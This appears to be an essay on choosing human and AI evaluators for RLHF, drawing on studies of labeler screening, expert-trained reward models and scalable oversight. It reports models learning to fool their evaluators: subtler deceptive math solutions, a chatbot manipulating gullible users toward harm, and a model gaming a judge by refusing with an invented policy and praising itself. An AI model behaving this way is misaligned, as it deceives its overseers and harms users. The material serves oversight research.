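A company could also ask three evaluators about each answer and go with the majority. If each evaluator independently accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.40, the majority accepts it with probability 0.35. If each accepts it with probability 0.65, the majority does so with probability 0.72. The individual probabilities are close to the freelancers' false acceptance rates before and after the model's task-specific training in the study by Wen and colleagues, so voting would have helped slightly before training and hurt afterwards.

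Selection and voting can be combined. If selection takes 5.5 points off a rate of 0.40, a majority vote then brings it to 0.27, a worthwhile improvement. If selection takes 5.5 points off 0.65, the majority figure is 0.64, hardly better than one unselected evaluator.

Even the modest benefit at 0.40 assumes that every wrong answer is equally convincing. Suppose instead that evaluators accept half of the wrong answers 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average is still 40%, but a majority vote of three evaluators would accept 41%, because voting adds more mistakes on the convincing answers than it removes on the others.

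Choosing raters for the same trait could make their mistakes cluster in this way. Three reflective evaluators will probably all catch an argument that contradicts itself, but an invented statistic may get past all of them. A reflective evaluator, a subject expert and a good fact-checker might share fewer mistakes, although nobody seems to have tested such a panel on convincing wrong answers.

Labelers' errors may have been nearly independent in an early OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which labelers chose the better of two summaries. One labeler's choice matched a researcher's 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers matched 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so even a perfect label would have matched a given researcher's choice only about 84% of the time. With that limit, independent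 errors would give the majority a match rate of about 78%, close to the actual result. Ignoring the researchers' disagreement would raise that estimate to about 81% and make the labelers appear to share more mistakes. However, these labelers were judging ordinary summaries, and no model had yet learned to exploit any weaknesses they shared.

The same project found that leaving out labels from workers who agreed less often with researchers didn't make the reward model more accurate, and that low-confidence labels were also worth keeping. A company that hires only the best evaluators may therefore lose more from fewer labels than it gains from better ones. But accuracy probably meant predicting people's preferences, so we can't tell from this finding whether better evaluators would have made the reward model harder to fool.

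### How laboratories have screened evaluators

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI hired the labeling company Scale AI and gave it instructions and about 100 example comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that when choosing the best of four answers, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but they agreed with the hired labelers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Later projects therefore selected people who agreed with the researchers.

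The best-documented example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists four criteria for choosing the model's labelers. Researchers checked how often candidates agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and about how to rank answers. They also graded the candidates' own replies to sensitive prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge. The cutoffs were about 75% agreement and about 6 out of 7 for the replies. None of these criteria measured whether a candidate could catch a convincing wrong answer.

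OpenAI's instructions to the InstructGPT labelers may have mattered more than which labelers it chose. When labeling the training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, so a labeler who noticed an error could have followed the instructions and still preferred the wrong answer. OpenAI reversed this priority for the final evaluations.

Meta's test for *Llama 2* (2023) was longer but also relied on agreement. Candidates took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing, and had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of a second set of questions. In a third test, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and passed if they agreed with the team's preferences on more than 26. Finally, they wrote replies for Meta to grade.

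*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls the idea behind OpenAI's approach "extension", because the labelers extend the researchers' judgment to more answers than the researchers could rate. This is reasonable if the researchers know best, but if a convincing answer fools them, their test will penalize candidates who see through it. Suppose Meta's 31 questions had objectively right answers and the team got five wrong. A candidate who got all 31 right would agree with the team on only 26 and fail.

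Some newer projects select evaluators for expertise. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, evaluators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. They could search the internet but not use language models. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models, researchers paid experts in 30 academic subjects and other fields $250 an hour, partly to confirm that the answers labeled correct were correct.

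It is hard to know how typical these examples are. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found little about how the companies select and train evaluators. The recent documents disclosed less about human feedback than the older ones. A company could already be testing its evaluators on deceptive answers without outsiders knowing.

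### Reward models from expert evaluators

Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on labels from different groups of evaluators. They then used two standard benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, to measure how often each model gave a correct answer a higher reward than a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%.

| Who supplied the labels | Comparisons collected | Code (RM-Bench) | Code (JudgeBench) | Wrong answer longer or more heavily formatted (RM-Bench) |
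|---|---|---|---|---|
| General evaluators | 18,638 | 63.1% | 59.5% | 67.5% |
| People with science or mathematics degrees | 4,918 | 68.5% | 66.7% | 70.1% |
| Software engineers | 8,857 | 65.5% | 54.8% | 52.2% |

A reward model trained on the software engineers' labels did little better than guessing on one of the two code tests, and also when the wrong answer was presented more impressively. Wang and colleagues think this happened because they had asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the code tests score only correctness. Raters' skill at finding bugs is of limited use if the company also asks them to judge how tidy the code is and combines everything into one preference.

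Labels from people with science or mathematics degrees did slightly better than the general labels, even though there were far fewer of them. Expertise could explain this, but these evaluators also judged different questions. The code results from JudgeBench are especially uncertain because the percentages fit a test of only 42 pairs, in which the gap between 59.5% and 66.7% would be three pairs.

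Combining the labels from all three groups produced a better reward model, but answer length still affected its choices. It preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but to a long wrong one only 59.8% of the time. For a reward model trained on the multilingual evaluators' labels, the same comparison showed a smaller drop, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Those evaluators were selected for fluency, not for subject knowledge, so expertise doesn't explain their advantage. It might be explained by their working for a different supplier or judging shorter answers.

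Wang and colleagues also used these reward models to train a language model, and its scores rose on several benchmarks. But they didn't measure whether it became more sycophantic or whether people accepted more of its wrong answers. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains one model on selected evaluators' judgments and another on ordinary evaluators' judgments of the same answers, then compares how often each model misleads people.

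Existing data could support part of such an experiment. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset in which four people with different levels of expertise judged each pair of answers. Researchers could train one reward model on the experts' choices and another on the others' choices, then test both on convincing errors. They would need more than agreement rates to interpret the result. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), highly educated evaluators with special training agreed with GPT-4 on 64% of 209 comparisons, while members of the public agreed with it on 44%. The comparisons had no gold labels, so the trained group may have been more accurate or may just have shared more of GPT-4's preferences.

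A company could also keep all its evaluators and give less weight to the unreliable ones. *REALM* (2026) does this without gold labels, by estimating each annotator's reliability while the model trains. It ranked annotators of known reliability correctly in all 15 tests, but its estimates were poor when there were only two possible labels. On one such task, its estimate for an annotator who was 90% reliable was 0.28. This is a serious limitation because comparisons of two answers also have two possible labels. And if a wrong answer fools most evaluators, a method like this may well rate the few who reject it as unreliable.

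### What the model learns from stricter evaluators

The comparisons so far treat the wrong answers as fixed, but training changes them. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers use bad reasoning and half use invented facts. Ordinary evaluators accept the bad reasoning 60% of the time and the invented facts 50% of the time, for an average of 55%. Reflective evaluators accept them 30% and 50% of the time, for an average of 40%. Before training, the reflective group therefore has a 15-point advantage. But the model will learn to give whichever kind of wrong answer its own evaluators accept more often. Ordinary evaluators will then accept 60% of its wrong answers, which will use bad reasoning, and reflective evaluators will accept 50%, which will use invented facts. The advantage shrinks to 10 points. If both groups accepted invented facts 60% of the time, it would disappear.

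Selecting evaluators can still have a lasting benefit. If the best remaining way to fool them earns less reward than a correct answer or an honest "I don't know", training gives the model no incentive to use it. Better evaluators may also make convincing errors so rare that the model doesn't produce any during training.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested adaptation with AI models in place of human evaluators. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they trained a model at OpenAI to write wrong solutions to school math problems that a smaller model, the verifier, would accept. After each round, they trained a new verifier on the earlier wrong solutions, with correct labels. The deceptive model needed more training to fool each new verifier than the last, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. Verifiers with a thousandth of the deceptive model's computing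 power were still vulnerable in later rounds. Those with a hundredth withstood every attack after the first round, at least for the 8,000 steps each attack lasted.

This supports choosing capable evaluators and continuing to train them. However, the wrong solutions also became subtler. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, but a later one might only misread the problem once. In a pilot, people working under a time limit caught fewer of the later errors, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot had design flaws. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) also found that the deceptive model needed more steps in the second round, but it didn't test people.

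Liu, Yu and colleagues report a more worrying result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They trained AI judges of different sizes to imitate a stronger judge, then trained language models to earn high scores from them. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, the models eventually earned nearly perfect scores from their own judge but poor scores from the stronger one. Using a larger judge delayed this but did not prevent it.

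Using judges that reasoned before scoring did not reliably solve the problem. The models they trained also got high scores from the stronger judge, but one did so with a trick that worked on both judges. When asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it refused, invented a policy against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy in all 100 answers the researchers inspected. On a separate benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated the model's creative writing above that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

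Few people would fall for that particular trick, but the results also raise a broader doubt about choosing raters by testing them before training. The largest non-reasoning judge agreed with the stronger judge slightly more than the smallest successful reasoning judge (88 and 86, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet training with the two had very different results. A candidate's score on a fixed set of answers may likewise be a poor guide to how well that person will resist being fooled by a model that learns from their verdicts.

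A few gullible evaluators can also do damage that an average across evaluators doesn't reveal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users seeking therapy, only 2% of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from background details and encouraged their harmful wishes, while treating everyone else appropriately. When the researchers used AI judges to filter out bad conversations, the manipulation sometimes became subtler. Hired evaluators are harder to target if the model knows nothing about who will rate its answer. The risk is greater when companies train on ratings from ordinary users, who reveal a lot about themselves and whom the company can't select.

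Differences between evaluators might be useful if the company trains the model with labels describing them. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with users' answers to one-digit addition problems, even when the answers were wrong. Each prompt included a label for how much the evaluator rewarded agreement. When later given a label for a strict evaluator, a kind not seen in training, the model agreed with 21.6% of the wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The method worked in six of nine runs. A company could try something similar by labeling each judgment with the evaluator's score on a test of discernment, but the evaluators in this experiment were a formula, and real ones are much harder to describe.

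### AI judges

When AI models supply the reward, a company can choose its judges far more easily than when people do. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested judge models of several strengths. When a stronger model chose an answer and argued for it alone, the judges were about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. They did better when a second model argued for the other answer.

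In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal examined which judges benefit from a second opinion. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution to a weaker judge. In the debate version, a critic also gave its reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. The researchers knew which solutions were correct and scored the judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong solutions.

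| Judge | Problems it could solve alone | Change in score with a critic | Checked claims itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B (code) | 59% | +1.4 (no clear effect) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3-4B (code) | 52% | −0.2 (no clear effect) | 67% → 53% |

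The last column covers only cases where the judge reached the right verdict. With a simpler prompt, the first judge's gain fell to 7.3 points.

The critic reduced the first three judges' false acceptance rates by 7.3 to 10.0 points without making them reject many more correct solutions. A single critique worked as well as a full debate.

Elasky and colleagues found that judges improved only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarizing them. A judge's ability to solve the problems alone didn't predict whether it would benefit, since Gemini 3 Flash could solve very few of the puzzles and still improved a lot. A judge's initial leaning didn't matter much either. Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions and the other two successful judges tended to accept wrong ones, but all three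 improved.

The experiment had only five pairs of models, and both conditions held or failed together in each pair, so it can't show which one matters more. The judges that stopped checking also had critics no better than themselves, so checking might not have helped them. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any model on the judges' verdicts. A model trained that way might learn to write wrong solutions that the critic also misses.
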